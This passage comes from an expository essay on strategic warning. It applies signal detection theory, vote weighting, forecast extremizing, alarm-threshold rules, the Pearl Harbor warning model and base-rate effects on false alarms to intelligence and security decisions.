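Counting votes gives each one equal weight. The Chair–Varshney rule, published in 1986, weights each vote by the voter's hit rate, *h*, and false alarm rate, *f*. A vote to raise the alarm adds log(*h*/*f*) to the total, and a vote against adds log((1 − *h*)/(1 − *f*)), which is negative for any voter who does better than guessing. The group raises the alarm if the total passes a threshold. When all the voters have the same hit and false alarm rates, the rule reduces to counting votes, and the threshold determines how many votes are needed to raise the alarm.

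Consider two analysts with the records of A (80% and 10%) and B (55% and 2.5%) who, unlike A and B, work from independent evidence. In natural logarithms the weights are:

| | Alarm | Silence |
|---|---|---|
| A's record | +2.08 | −1.50 |
| B's record | +3.09 | −0.77 |

The two analysts are equally skilled, but an alarm means more from the one who is more reluctant to warn, and silence means more from the other. If only the reluctant analyst warns, the log likelihood ratios add up to 1.59, so the disagreement is evidence of an invasion, with a likelihood ratio of about 5.

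The rule is optimal only if the votes are independent within the invasion cases and within the quiet cases. The original A and B, who share the same evidence, violate this condition completely. Whenever B warns, A does too, so A's alarm adds no information to B's. The correct likelihood ratio when both warn is therefore B's own, 22. Multiplying it by A's ratio of 8 would wrongly give 176.

Applying the rule also requires knowing how reliable each voter is. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for combining sensors, stresses that the choice of rule depends on what information the centre has. *Decision Fusion with Unknown Sensor Detection Probability* (2013) explains why a sensor's hit rate is harder to determine than its false alarm rate. Engineers can calculate the false alarm rate from the sensor's threshold and the background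 noise, but the hit rate depends on an event whose features they don't know.

Warning staffs have the same difficulty because they can learn from hundreds of quiet borders but only a few invasions. A's record is consistent with true hit rates from 58% to 92%. Over that range, the weight of A's alarm rises only from 1.76 to 2.22, while the weight of A's silence more than triples in size, from −0.76 to −2.42. A staff with few past invasions to score can therefore give an alarm a reasonable weight, but should be much less sure how much weight to give a silence.

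### Experiments with groups

Robert Sorkin, a psychologist at the University of Florida, went on to test how well people combine evidence when they can interact, work that McClelland recommended to the intelligence agencies. In *Signal-Detection Analysis of Group Decision Making* (2001), Sorkin, Hays and West gave groups a visual detection task and compared them with a statistically ideal group with the same size, member skill and correlation between members' judgments. The groups followed the theory's predictions, but larger groups fell further below the ideal because members put less effort into their own judgments, not because they combined them badly. *Assessing and Improving Team Decision Making* (Sorkin, 2002) later reported that team members weighted sources according to the sources' expertise, bias and correlation, though sometimes not optimally.

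In the best-known experiments, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010, *Optimally interacting minds*) showed pairs of people two very brief displays, one of which contained a patch with slightly higher contrast than the others. Each person privately chose the display they thought contained it. If they disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint answer. The study measured sensitivity, *s*, by how steeply a person's choices changed with the contrast.

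In the first experiment, with 15 pairs of similar ability, the pairs were reliably more sensitive than their better members. The partners could have shared both what they had seen and how reliable it was, which would give a joint sensitivity of √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²), the same formula as for independent indicators. Or they could have shared only their confidence, which would give (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2. The two formulas agree when the partners are equally good. But if one has a sensitivity of 1 and the other 0.3, the first gives 1.04 and the second 0.92, which is worse than the better partner alone. Under the second formula, a pair does better than its better member only if the weaker partner's sensitivity is more than √2 − 1, or about 0.41, times the stronger partner's.

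Bahrami and colleagues tested these explanations with 11 new pairs by secretly adding visual noise to one or both partners' displays on randomly chosen trials. The pairs still gained when both partners had the same amount of noise, but not when only one had it. In most cases where one partner was less than 40% as sensitive as the other, the pair did worse than its better member. These results match the confidence formula. The pairs behaved like an analyst who adds up indicators without weighting them by quality.

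Two more experiments tested whether the pairs needed discussion or feedback to benefit from working together. Fourteen pairs who could see each other's choices but not discuss them did no better than their better member, even though they learned the correct answer after every trial. Eleven pairs who could talk but never learned the correct answers did outperform their better member. The second result is encouraging for intelligence analysts, who rarely get such feedback, though spotting a faint patch is far simpler than judging a foreign leader's plans.

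The review *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* reports that, in later work, the loss with unequal partners persisted even when the same partner had the noisy display every time. The loss disappeared when partners communicated their confidence on a fixed non-verbal scale, though well-matched pairs gained less from the scale than from free conversation. Another review, *Making better decisions in groups*, describes a general "equality bias", in which small groups weight everyone's opinion equally despite differences in ability. This bias may help groups avoid conflict or spread responsibility for difficult decisions.

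Replications have been mixed. In *Group decision-making is optimal in adolescence*, 18 pairs of younger adolescents outperformed their better members by 13% on average, and 16 older pairs did so by 25%. In *Human pairs show collective benefit in olfactory perception* (Yavuz, Sayahpour and colleagues, 2025), 20 pairs identified smells and told them apart. The pairs beat their members' average but did not beat their better members overall.

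The smell study did find larger gains in well-matched pairs, but this result calls for caution because the measures of similarity and gain both divide by the better member's score. A lucky score therefore lowers both and makes them look related. Yavuz and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring similarity with a test taken some weeks earlier. Similarity still predicted the gain in telling smells apart, but not in identifying them. The 2010 experiment with random visual noise is better evidence because the experimenters created the differences in ability themselves.

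All of these tasks asked people to choose between alternatives, whereas a warning staff decides whether a signal is present. *Dyadic interaction enhances sensitivity and shifts decision criterion* (Kawachi and Kawachi, 2026) tested that kind of decision with 22 pairs of friends, who watched flickering photographs, half of which contained a change. The average hit rate was 53% for individuals and 70% for pairs, while the false alarm rate stayed at about 1%. Pairs were more sensitive than their better members and also readier to report a change. Another 26 people who answered twice on their own did not show this improvement, so a second look does not explain the pairs' advantage.

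Even so, discussion was not obviously better than simply reporting a change whenever either person saw one. If the friends' misses had been independent, that rule would have produced a hit rate of about 78%. Both friends probably missed changes in the same photographs, which would lower that figure. False alarms were too rare, at about one for every two people over the whole session, to measure the shift in criterion precisely.

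Discussion can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2026) cite several experiments with this result in *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*. In their own study of 105 pairs answering general-knowledge questions, discussion produced the most accurate answers but also raised confidence, especially when both partners were confident people. They also describe work by the psychologist Asher Koriat in which pairs kept following the more confident partner on questions where confidence was misleading, and did worse than individuals. The analysts who agreed in 1990 that Iraq was too exhausted for another war would have gained little from comparing their confidence.

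### Averaging forecasts and making them bolder

When analysts state probabilities, a manager can average them without holding a meeting. Individual errors partly cancel, although *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) notes that the average is often only modestly better than a randomly chosen forecaster. One reason is that people who judge separately still tend to use similar information, as *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) points out.

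Averaging has the opposite weakness when forecasters know different things. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) retells Philip Tetlock's example of a president whose ten advisers each put the chance of success at 70%. If the advisers are clones with the same information, the answer is 70%. If each has reached 70% from separate evidence, the president should be far more confident. If they all started from 50%, each adviser's evidence favours success by 7 to 3, and ten independent pieces of evidence that strong give odds of about 4,800 to 1.

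Real advisers fall somewhere between fully independent and fully redundant. For equally skilled forecasters in the bell-curve model, the log odds of the best estimate are the average of the forecasters' log odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), multiplied by the effective number of independent sources. Ten advisers with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.82 independent sources, so if they all say 70%, the best estimate is 82%. Forecasters call this adjustment *extremizing*. Mandel and Barnes's correction for underconfident analysts uses the same arithmetic, but an average can be too cautious even if every forecaster is perfectly calibrated.

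Extremizing, which moves a group's average forecast further from 50%, improved the accuracy of Tetlock's groups in the IARPA tournament. It might change an estimate of 30% to 15% or 10%, which means multiplying the log-odds by about 2 or 2.6. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) proves that, in its model, a small amount of extremizing is more likely to improve a standard average than to harm it whenever the forecasters have different amounts of information. The right amount should depend on how much information they share. According to *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), a team that works closely together needs little extremizing, while forecasts from widely different sources need a lot.

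Extremizing fails when a manager mistakes agreement for independent confirmation. If ten analysts have read the same cable, their average forecast needs no extremizing, and applying a multiplier from a diverse tournament would make it overconfident. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) identifies AI models as a newer source of overlap, since many forecasters can consult them privately without realising that their colleagues have done the same. Extremizing also worsens forecasts that are already too confident, like those of the officials in Friedman's survey.

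Rare events pose a worse problem, because the usual extremizing formula pushes every forecast away from 50%. Suppose two analysts start from a 4% chance of invasion, and each finds independent evidence that raises it to 20%. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 6, so the combined estimate should be 60%. The average is 20%, and extremizing it with a multiplier of 2 lowers it to 6%, even though both analysts found evidence of an invasion. Applying the multiplier to the distance from the 4% starting point, in log odds, gives the correct 60%, but it requires the analysts to agree on a base rate before they look at the evidence.

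## Where to set the alarm: a false alarm limit or the lowest expected cost

Combining the evidence gives a warning staff a likelihood ratio, but someone still has to choose how high the ratio must be before the staff raises the alarm. A government can limit the false alarm rate and catch as many real events as that limit allows, or it can assign a cost to each kind of error and choose the criterion with the lowest expected cost. With the same evidence, the two approaches can produce hit rates as different as 26% and 73%.

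### The most hits for a given false alarm rate

Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, found the best way to decide when to raise an alarm under a limit on false alarms. They compared tests that wrongly reject a hypothesis equally often, and asked which rejects it most often when it is false. For a warning staff, the hypothesis is that nothing is coming, so a wrong rejection is a false alarm and a correct one is a hit. Their answer, now called the Neyman–Pearson lemma, is to raise the alarm whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold, set so that the false alarm rate just reaches the limit. No other rule using the same evidence gives a higher hit rate within that limit.

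Suppose a staff monitors the radio traffic of a neighbouring army and has this invented record:

| Traffic in a week | Share of quiet weeks | Share of weeks before an invasion | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 2% | 20% | 10 |
| Low | 18% | 10% | 0.56 |
| Normal | 60% | 20% | 0.33 |
| High | 17% | 30% | 1.8 |
| Very high | 3% | 20% | 6.7 |

Under a 5% false alarm limit, the staff should warn when the army goes silent or when traffic is very high. This reaches the limit and catches 40% of invasions. A staff that treated only heavy traffic as a warning sign would catch about 24%. Warning whenever traffic was very high would leave it 2 percentage points below the limit, which it could use by also warning in two of every 17 weeks of high traffic, chosen at random.

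The proof uses the same comparison. It sets the lemma's rule against any rival with the same false alarm rate and leaves out the readings on which both raise an alarm. The remaining alarms cover the same share of quiet weeks under either rule, 2% in this example. But the lemma's remaining alarms all fall on readings above the threshold, while the rival's all fall on readings at or below it, so the rival catches fewer invasions for the same number of false alarms. Here, the lemma's alarms on silence catch 20% of invasions, while the rival's alarms on randomly chosen weeks of high traffic catch only 3.5%.

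In the bell-curve model with equal widths, the likelihood ratio always rises with the strength of the evidence, so the best rule is to warn whenever the evidence is stronger than some threshold. A 5% false alarm limit puts that threshold 1.64 standard deviations above the average quiet case, however good the evidence is.

The lemma doesn't help choose between false alarm limits of 5% and 1%. Neyman and Pearson compared that choice to Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes a court should require for a conviction. The answer depends on whether the punishment is death or a fine, and on how dangerous released criminals are. They wrote that mathematics could show how to control the two risks, but that striking the balance "must be left to the investigator". They also said little about prior probabilities, which they took up in a sequel, *The testing of statistical hypotheses in relation to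 probabilities a priori*.

### The lowest expected cost

Let *q* be the probability that the event is real, once the staff has seen the evidence. An alarm is then a mistake with probability 1 − *q*, and silence is a mistake with probability *q*. If a false alarm costs *F* and a miss costs *M*, the alarm is the cheaper choice when

(1 − *q*) × *F* < *q* × *M*

or, rearranged, when the odds *q*/(1 − *q*) exceed *F*/*M*. Bayes' rule gives those odds as the odds before the evidence, *p*/(1 − *p*), times the likelihood ratio. The staff should therefore raise the alarm when

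likelihood ratio > ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (*F*/*M*)

Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, credit this formula to a 1954 paper by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox. The formula sets a higher threshold for an alarm when the event is rare or false alarms are harmful, and a lower one when misses are harmful.

*F* and *M* are easy to get wrong because each compares an error with the right response to the same case. *M* is the damage from an attack without warning minus the damage (including the cost of the response) from the same attack with a warning. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) illustrates the calculation with early-1990s estimates of the cost of lead poisoning. An undetected case cost $6,159 and a detected one $4,361, so a miss cost $1,798. If a warning would not change what leaders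 could do, *M* is therefore zero, however terrible the attack is.

The rule can also take the form of a probability. Solving the first inequality for *q* gives

alarm if *q* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the staff should warn whenever the probability *q* exceeds 1 in 11, or 9.1%. The base rate *p* is absent from this version only because *q* already reflects it.

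The best criterion is the point on the ROC curve where the slope equals ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (*F*/*M*). If the staff lowers its criterion slightly, the hit rate and the false alarm rate both rise. The ratio of the first increase to the second is the slope of the curve, which equals the likelihood ratio at the criterion. To the left of the best point the curve is steeper, so lowering the criterion adds enough hits to outweigh the added false alarms. To the right the curve is flatter, and the added false alarms do more harm than the added hits prevent.

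### One illustration under both rules

Suppose that the evidence has a d′ of 1, that 10% of the cases a staff reviews are real, and that a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm. All these numbers are illustrative. The cost rule sets the likelihood-ratio threshold at 9 × 1/10, or 0.9, which is 0.39 standard deviations above the average quiet case. The hit rate is then about 0.73 and the false alarm rate 0.35. Under a 5% limit, the hit rate is 0.26. In 1,000 cases, with a false alarm costing one unit and totals rounded to the nearest ten:

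| Rule | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost | 73 | 27 | 312 | 580 |
| 5% limit | 26 | 74 | 45 | 790 |
| Always warn | 100 | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| Never warn | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1,000 |

The cost rule produces more than four false alarms for every hit. Given these costs and such weak evidence, no rule can do better, though so many false alarms look like incompetence. The threshold is below 1 because misses are so costly here that always warning would have a lower expected cost than never warning. The staff should therefore sometimes warn on evidence that is slightly more typical of a quiet case.

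People can set a 5% false alarm limit without stating any costs or base rates, but the formula can be worked backwards to find which values would justify it. The likelihood ratio at the 5% criterion is 3.1. If 10% of cases are real, this criterion is best only if a miss costs 2.9 times as much as a false alarm. If a miss costs ten times as much, it is best only if about 3% of cases are real. Kaivanto and Steel call this reverse engineering, and caution that the values that would justify a limit may have nothing to do with why people adopted it. The implied values also change with the quality of the evidence. If new sources raised d′ to 2, the same limit would imply a cost ratio of 2.5, even if nobody's view of costs had changed.

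### When each rule is defensible

A limit on false alarms makes sense when an outside constraint sets it, such as the number of alerts a crisis staff can investigate. Swets and colleagues suggest using one when people can say that a certain false alarm rate is acceptable and a higher one intolerable. A limit also suits a staff that can measure its false alarm rate from hundreds of quiet cases but has no agreed base rate or cost of a miss.

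A strict-sounding limit can make a system nearly useless without anyone intending it. *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory* (Scurich, John and Burns), a study funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, examined how to pick out low-risk air passengers for quicker screening. Officials might naturally limit the share of riskier passengers who get the quicker screening by mistake. With a d′ of 1, a 10% limit would exclude about 60% of low-risk passengers from quicker screening, and a 1% limit would exclude about 90%.

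The cost rule makes these choices explicit, so people can debate them, but wrong inputs can make it worse than a crude limit on false alarms. The base rate matters especially. Kaivanto and Steel applied one estimate of the costs of tuberculosis testing, in which a false positive cost 1/400 as much as a missed case, to three populations and assumed a test with a d′ of 1. The best criterion would give a false alarm rate of about 2% in the United States (50 cases per 100,000 people), about 10% in Romania (118 per 100,000) and 78% in Zambia's Lusaka province (870 per 100,000). The true costs surely differ between these places, but the example shows how even a staff that agrees about costs can set the criterion far from the best one if it has the base rate wrong.

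For events with no track record, estimating *p* is a hard problem in its own right. Suppose the staff in the illustration sets its criterion for a base rate of 10% and turns out to be wrong. The average costs per 1,000 cases, again rounded, would be:

| True base rate | Cost rule set for 10% | 5% limit | Minimax | Never warn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 370 | 120 | 690 | 100 |
| 10% | 580 | 790 | 690 | 1,000 |
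| 30% | 1,060 | 2,260 | 690 | 3,000 |

If only 1% of cases are real, the staff's calculated criterion costs three times as much as the 5% false alarm limit and nearly four times as much as having no warning system. If 30% are real, the 5% limit costs more than twice as much as the cost rule.

*Minimax* is the cautious alternative for a government that distrusts every estimate of the base rate. It chooses the criterion that minimizes the highest average cost possible at any base rate. Because average cost changes linearly with the base rate, it is highest either when no cases are real or when all are. It equals the false alarm rate times *F* if none are real, and the miss rate times *M* if all are. Raising the criterion lowers the first cost and raises the second, so the larger of the two is lowest when they are equal. In the illustration, this happens at a false alarm rate of 69% and a hit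 rate of 93%, and the average cost is then the same at every base rate.

That is the criterion that minimizes expected cost when the base rate is 21%. Using minimax therefore amounts to assuming a particular, rather high base rate, and it still requires knowing both costs. It also gives absurd results when misses are very costly. If a miss cost 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, a staff using minimax would raise the alarm in about 98% of quiet cases.

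All three rules assume that the evidence doesn't depend on the criterion, but an enemy who learns the criterion can try to stay just below it. Scurich and colleagues found that the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) handles this problem by avoiding a fixed cutoff. A passenger with a better risk score is more likely to get quicker screening, but no score guarantees it, so an attacker cannot count on finding someone who will get through. Against an opponent who doesn't adapt, this randomness only reduces accuracy, as the Neyman–Pearson lemma implies, so it is useful only if it deters or confuses someone.

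### Criteria that nobody worked out

Many organisations have used none of these rules. Swets (1992) pointed out in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics* that decision analysis can help fit a threshold to its situation and purpose. In their later article, Swets, Dawes and Monahan described what happens when organisations set thresholds without it.

Manufacturers of early HIV blood tests chose the thresholds and apparently published no reasons. One test caught 95% of infections with a false alarm rate of 17%, while another, about equally accurate overall, caught 92% with a false alarm rate of 5%. The companies had designed the thresholds for screening donated blood, where a false alarm means discarding a pint of uninfected blood. Clinics kept the same thresholds when they began using the tests to diagnose people, across groups whose infection rates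 ranged from 30 to 45,000 per 100,000. If the costs of errors were equal, the best likelihood-ratio threshold would have been about 3,000 for the group with the lowest rate and about 1 for the group with the highest.

The US Air Force had a similar problem with cracks in aircraft. In the 1970s it took 149 metal specimens around 17 bases and asked 121 technicians to inspect them with ultrasound and 133 to use another electronic method. The technicians' false alarm rates, the share of sound metal they called cracked, ranged from zero to almost 100%. Their skill also varied from base to base, but Swets and colleagues concluded that the Air Force had no control over its technicians' criteria. Commercial weather forecasters, by contrast, had adopted the cost formula by the mid-1970s.

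*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) reviews decades of experiments and field studies, including some on military target detection, in which people did not adjust their criterion enough when base rates or payoffs changed. Researchers call this "sluggish beta", after the usual symbol for the likelihood ratio at the criterion. A warning staff that relies on experience and instinct to set its criterion will probably be too slow to lower it when a crisis begins and to raise it again afterwards.

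### Graded alerts

The cost rule can also set the criteria for a graded alert scale like the one Swets and colleagues describe, in which higher probabilities trigger stronger actions. Each step up is worth taking when the probability of the event, multiplied by the additional damage the step would prevent, exceeds the step's additional cost.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a surprise attack would do 1,000 units of damage and that a government has three possible responses, each of which builds on the last:

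| Step | Extra cost | Extra damage prevented if the attack comes | Take the step above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel leave and add patrols | 2 | 200 | 1% |
| Send the fleet to sea | 20 | 400 | 5% |
| Mobilise the reserves | 100 | 200 | 50% |

If the base rate is 0.5%, these thresholds correspond to likelihood ratios of about 2, 10 and 199. Evidence far too weak to justify mobilisation can therefore justify extra patrols. A staff whose only alarm is tied to mobilisation would have to keep quiet about such evidence.

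The arithmetic also shows how many levels an alert scale needs. Each level needs its own response, because otherwise reaching it changes nothing. If sending the fleet to sea cost only 1 unit, its threshold would be 0.25%, lower than the threshold for the patrols that are supposed to come first. The government should then combine the two steps into one level, with a threshold of 3/600, or 0.5%.

### Lead time and the Pearl Harbor model

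The rules so far leave out timing, but an alarm that comes too late for the response is a miss. Waiting usually brings better evidence, and the staff has to decide whether that evidence is worth the lost time.

In the illustration with a d′ of 1, deciding now whether to warn has an average cost of about 0.58 units per case. Suppose that waiting a month would raise d′ to 2, but an alarm would then prevent only half as much damage. With the best criterion, the staff would make far fewer errors after the wait, but the average cost would rise to 0.71 because each hit would be worth less. If the late alarm kept 80% of its value, waiting would lower the average cost to 0.47. Waiting breaks even when the late alarm keeps about two-thirds of its value. A staff could do better still by warning now when the evidence is already strong and waiting only when it isn't.

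This choice is central to Blum and Paté-Cornell's model of Pearl Harbor, which follows a naval analyst from 27 November 1941. The Americans had last picked up radio signals from the Japanese carriers the day before, and believed the carriers were in home waters near Sasebo. Every 12 hours, the model updates the probabilities of where the carriers are and where they are heading, based on the continued radio silence, and projects their movements forward. The analyst then decides again whether to issue an alert for one of six possible targets.

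Each alert triggers a planned response with its own cost and minimum lead time. The minimum is two days for Oahu, where Pearl Harbor is, and a week for Singapore and Borneo. Warning earlier than necessary has no benefit and has a drawback, because American commanders wanted to delay the war while they reinforced the Philippines. Blum and Paté-Cornell represent this by discounting future costs at 1.5% a day, which gives the analyst a reason to wait until there is just enough time left to respond.

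The model issues an alert for Oahu on 2 December, five days before the attack, even though the analyst initially gives Oahu only a 9.5% probability of being the target, against 85.5% for Manila Bay. On 2 December, the chance of an attack on Oahu in the next few days is still too small to show on the published graph. Three days later, the chance of an attack within four days is only about half a percent.

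The costs explain the result. Blum and Paté-Cornell set the loss from a surprise attack on Oahu at 1 and the cost of an alert there at 0.00001, so an alert is worthwhile when the chance of preventing the loss exceeds about 1 in 100,000. If they had set the cost of the alert at a hundredth of the loss, a half-percent chance would not have justified it. They searched official records for the values American leaders held but found none they could use, so they chose the costs and lead times from their own sense of history. They call the analysis entirely illustrative and acknowledge that the alert depends strongly on these inputs.

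The model shows that the most probable target need not be the one to warn about, a point that the naval analysts who concentrated on South-East Asia could have used. It does not show that a competent analyst in 1941 would have warned Hawaii. A threshold of 1 in 100,000 would also have kept the fleet on alert through many other tense weeks, with the loss of training that the commanders had worried about. Because the model covers only one crisis, it cannot be used to total those false alarms. Blum and Paté-Cornell consider their method better suited to tactical than to strategic warning, partly because it can only produce alerts for attacks that someone has already imagined.

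### Who should set the costs

If the criterion depends on costs, whoever sets it is making a value judgment. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about whether experts should make such judgments. Kaivanto and Steel trace the debate to Richard Rudner, who argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid them, because they have to decide when the evidence is good enough to accept a hypothesis, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. A claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison needs stronger evidence than a claim that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let others decide. Heather Douglas has since argued that scientists have a moral duty to consider the harm their errors could do.

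Jeffrey's division of labour suits intelligence agencies well in principle. The analyst would estimate *q*, and the policymaker, who answers to the public for the consequences, would compare it with *F*/(*F* + *M*). This division also avoids counting the costs twice. An analyst who believes the chance of an attack is 5% but reports 20%, because missing it would be a catastrophe, has already allowed for the cost of a miss. A president who then applies a 10% threshold for the same reason will act on the report, even though the analyst's actual estimate is below that threshold.

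But a president cannot read every estimate, so somebody further down has to decide which ones deserve attention, and that decision is itself an alarm with a criterion. Blum and Paté-Cornell therefore have the analyst issue the alert using the policymaker's costs for misses and false alarms, since analysts are not supposed to act on their own preferences. Otherwise, analysts may well use their own costs, which depend on whether their superiors last punished a miss or a false alarm.

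The best compromise is for policymakers to set the threshold for each response in advance and for analysts to apply it. Policymakers needn't put a price on a lost fleet, because only the ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false alarm matters. An official can ask a minister how likely an attack would have to be before the minister would want the ships at sea. If the answer is 10%, the minister is treating a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm, and can reconsider if that sounds wrong.

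A minister's answer may still not reflect everyone's interests. Kaivanto and Steel ask whether the threshold for a medical test reflects the costs to the patient, the doctor, the hospital or the insurer, and Scurich and colleagues warn that the trade-offs implicit in airport screening may not be acceptable to everyone they affect. In strategic warning, a navy loses training when there is a false alarm, while a miss harms the people under attack, so a navy that sets the criterion alone will probably set it too high.

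## Why most alerts for rare events are false

Most alerts for a rare event are false, even when the evidence is excellent and a minister has chosen the alarm threshold with care. Once the alarm has gone off, the minister wants to know how likely the event is. That probability is the *positive predictive value*, the share of alerts that are true, which equals one minus the false alarm ratio.

### From counts to odds

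McClelland gives the example of a company where 2% of employees use drugs. Its screening test has a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Sara, an employee picked at random, tests positive. Of every 1,000 employees, 20 use drugs, and the test correctly identifies 19 of them. It also wrongly flags 49 of the 980 who don't. Only 19 of the 68 positive results are therefore correct, so the chance that Sara uses drugs is 28%.

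Bayes' rule turns these counts into a formula. With a base rate *p*, a hit rate *h* and a false alarm rate *f*,

positive predictive value = *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The numerator is the share of all employees who use drugs and test positive (1.9%), and the denominator is the share who test positive for any reason (6.8%). Dividing the true alerts by the false ones, instead of by all alerts, gives a simpler version:

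odds after the alert = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *h*/*f*

The first term is the odds before the alert, and the second is the alert's likelihood ratio. Sara's odds start at 1 to 49. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.05, or 19, so her odds rise to 19 to 49. The same test multiplies anyone's odds by 19, but the odds it starts from can differ enormously:

| Base rate | Odds before | Odds after a positive result | Share of alerts that are true |
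|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 19 to 9 | 68% |
| 2% | 1 to 49 | 19 to 49 | 28% |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 19 to 999 | 2% |

Many real base rates are near the bottom of this table. Screening finds three or four breast cancers per 1,000 women in North America, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. At that rate, about 6% of alerts from a test as good as the company's would be true.

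Few real tests are that good. A 95% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate correspond to a d′ of 3.3, and Scurich and colleagues note that researchers rarely report values of 3 or more. Their paper lists values of 1.0 for tornado forecasts, 2.0 for a common prostate cancer test and 1.5 to 2.7 for polygraphs. With a d′ of 2 and the same 5% false alarm rate, the company's test would catch 64% of users, and 21% of its alerts would be true.

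The likelihood ratio of 19 is also an average over all positive results, strong and weak. In the bell-curve model, this test's criterion lies midway between the average scores of users and non-users, where the likelihood ratio is 1. So an employee who only just tests positive is no more likely to use drugs than before the test, while one who scores as high as the average user has an 82% chance of being a user. An alert is therefore much more useful if it includes the strength of the evidence.

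### How low the false alarm rate must be

Half of the alerts are true when the odds after an alert are even. Setting them to 1 and solving for *f* gives

*f* = *h* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

For at least half of the alerts for a rare event to be true, the false alarm rate must be about as low as the base rate or lower. With a hit rate of 95%, it can be at most 1.9% if the base rate is 2%, and just under 0.1% if the base rate is 0.1%.

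One way to make half of the alerts true is to raise the criterion, but this lowers the hit rate. At a base rate of 0.1%, the company's hit rate would fall from 95% to 50%. If its d′ were only 2, it would catch just 1.5% of the users it is looking for.

A second test may be better. If its errors are independent of the first test's, two positive results have a likelihood ratio of 19 × 19, or 361. At a 2% base rate, that raises the share of true alerts to 88%, and the two tests together still catch 90% of users. But if a prescribed medicine caused Sara's first positive result, it will probably cause a second one too.

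### Frequent checks and long watch lists

A false alarm rate applies to a single check, and a warning staff makes many. Suppose that each check has a 1% false alarm rate and that errors are independent. In a year when nothing happens:

| Schedule | Checks | Average number of false alarms | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threat, monthly | 12 | 0.12 | 11% |
| One threat, weekly | 52 | 0.52 | 41% |
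| One threat, daily | 365 | 3.65 | 97% |
| 40 threats, weekly | 2,080 | 20.8 | almost 100% |

To keep the chance of a false alarm in a year to 5%, the staff with 40 threats would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 40,000 per check. Real errors aren't independent, since a month-long exercise can set off the alarm four weeks in a row. This clustering lowers the chance of any false alarm in a given year but doesn't change the average number.

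Frequent checks also lower the base rate for each check. If the chance of an invasion is 2% a year and signs appear only in the final week before it, the base rate for a weekly check is about 0.04%. At the company test's hit and false alarm rates, fewer than 1% of the weekly alerts would be true. Checking often can still be worthwhile because it gives leaders more time to respond, but each check needs a higher criterion.

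Computer security is an extreme example. An intrusion detection system reads a network's activity logs and raises an alarm when something looks like a break-in. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small site with about two dozen users, where computers write a million log records a day. Two break-ins occur daily, and each affects about ten records. If every ten records count as one event, the site has 100,000 events a day, of which two are break-ins.

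A false alarm rate of 0.1% here means 100 false alarms a day, so at most 2% of alarms are real. For two-thirds of alarms to be real, the system needs a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 and a perfect hit rate. The hit rate matters much less, since lowering it to 70% at the same false alarm rate only reduces the share of real alarms to 58%. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits these systems more than the ability to recognise intrusions.

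Axelsson then compared this requirement with published tests, using the most favourable figures from each. Several systems had false alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. At those rates, between one alarm in ten and one in a thousand would have been real. Systems that flagged any unusual behaviour did worst. Some systems that looked for the signatures of known attacks came close to the requirement, but signature systems detected far fewer attacks of kinds that were new to them. A strategic warning staff faces the same dilemma, because it can reduce false alarms by watching only for familiar preparations, but can then miss an enemy who tries something new.

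Axelsson acknowledged that these numbers are assumptions. They also depend on what counts as a case. If each case were a whole day, every case would contain an intrusion and the base rate would be 100%. A false alarm rate therefore means little without its unit. At this site, a rate of 1 in 100,000 per event produces one false alarm a day.

Axelsson expected the problem to grow, because faster computers would produce more records while break-ins were unlikely to increase as quickly. An intelligence agency that collects more messages can have the same problem. More data helps if it adds evidence about cases the agency is already watching, but does harm if each new message can set off another alarm.

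### When mostly false alerts are the best policy

A good detector with a well-chosen criterion can still have a high false alarm ratio. If a miss does 49 times as much harm as a false alarm, warning whenever the probability of the event exceeds 2% minimizes expected harm. An alert just above that threshold is worth raising even though it is about 98% likely to be false.

With this invented cost ratio and the evidence from the company's test, the best criterion at each base rate gives:

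| Base rate | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | 13% | 46% |
| 2% | 95% | 5% | 28% |
| 0.1% | 77% | 0.5% | 13% |

Most alerts are false in every row, yet any other criterion would lead to greater losses overall. Warning staff can point this out to an official who complains that they are usually wrong. McClelland likewise suggests using the theory to explain to policymakers why false alarms are inevitable when, for example, only a tiny fraction of the people who park near Times Square are terrorists.

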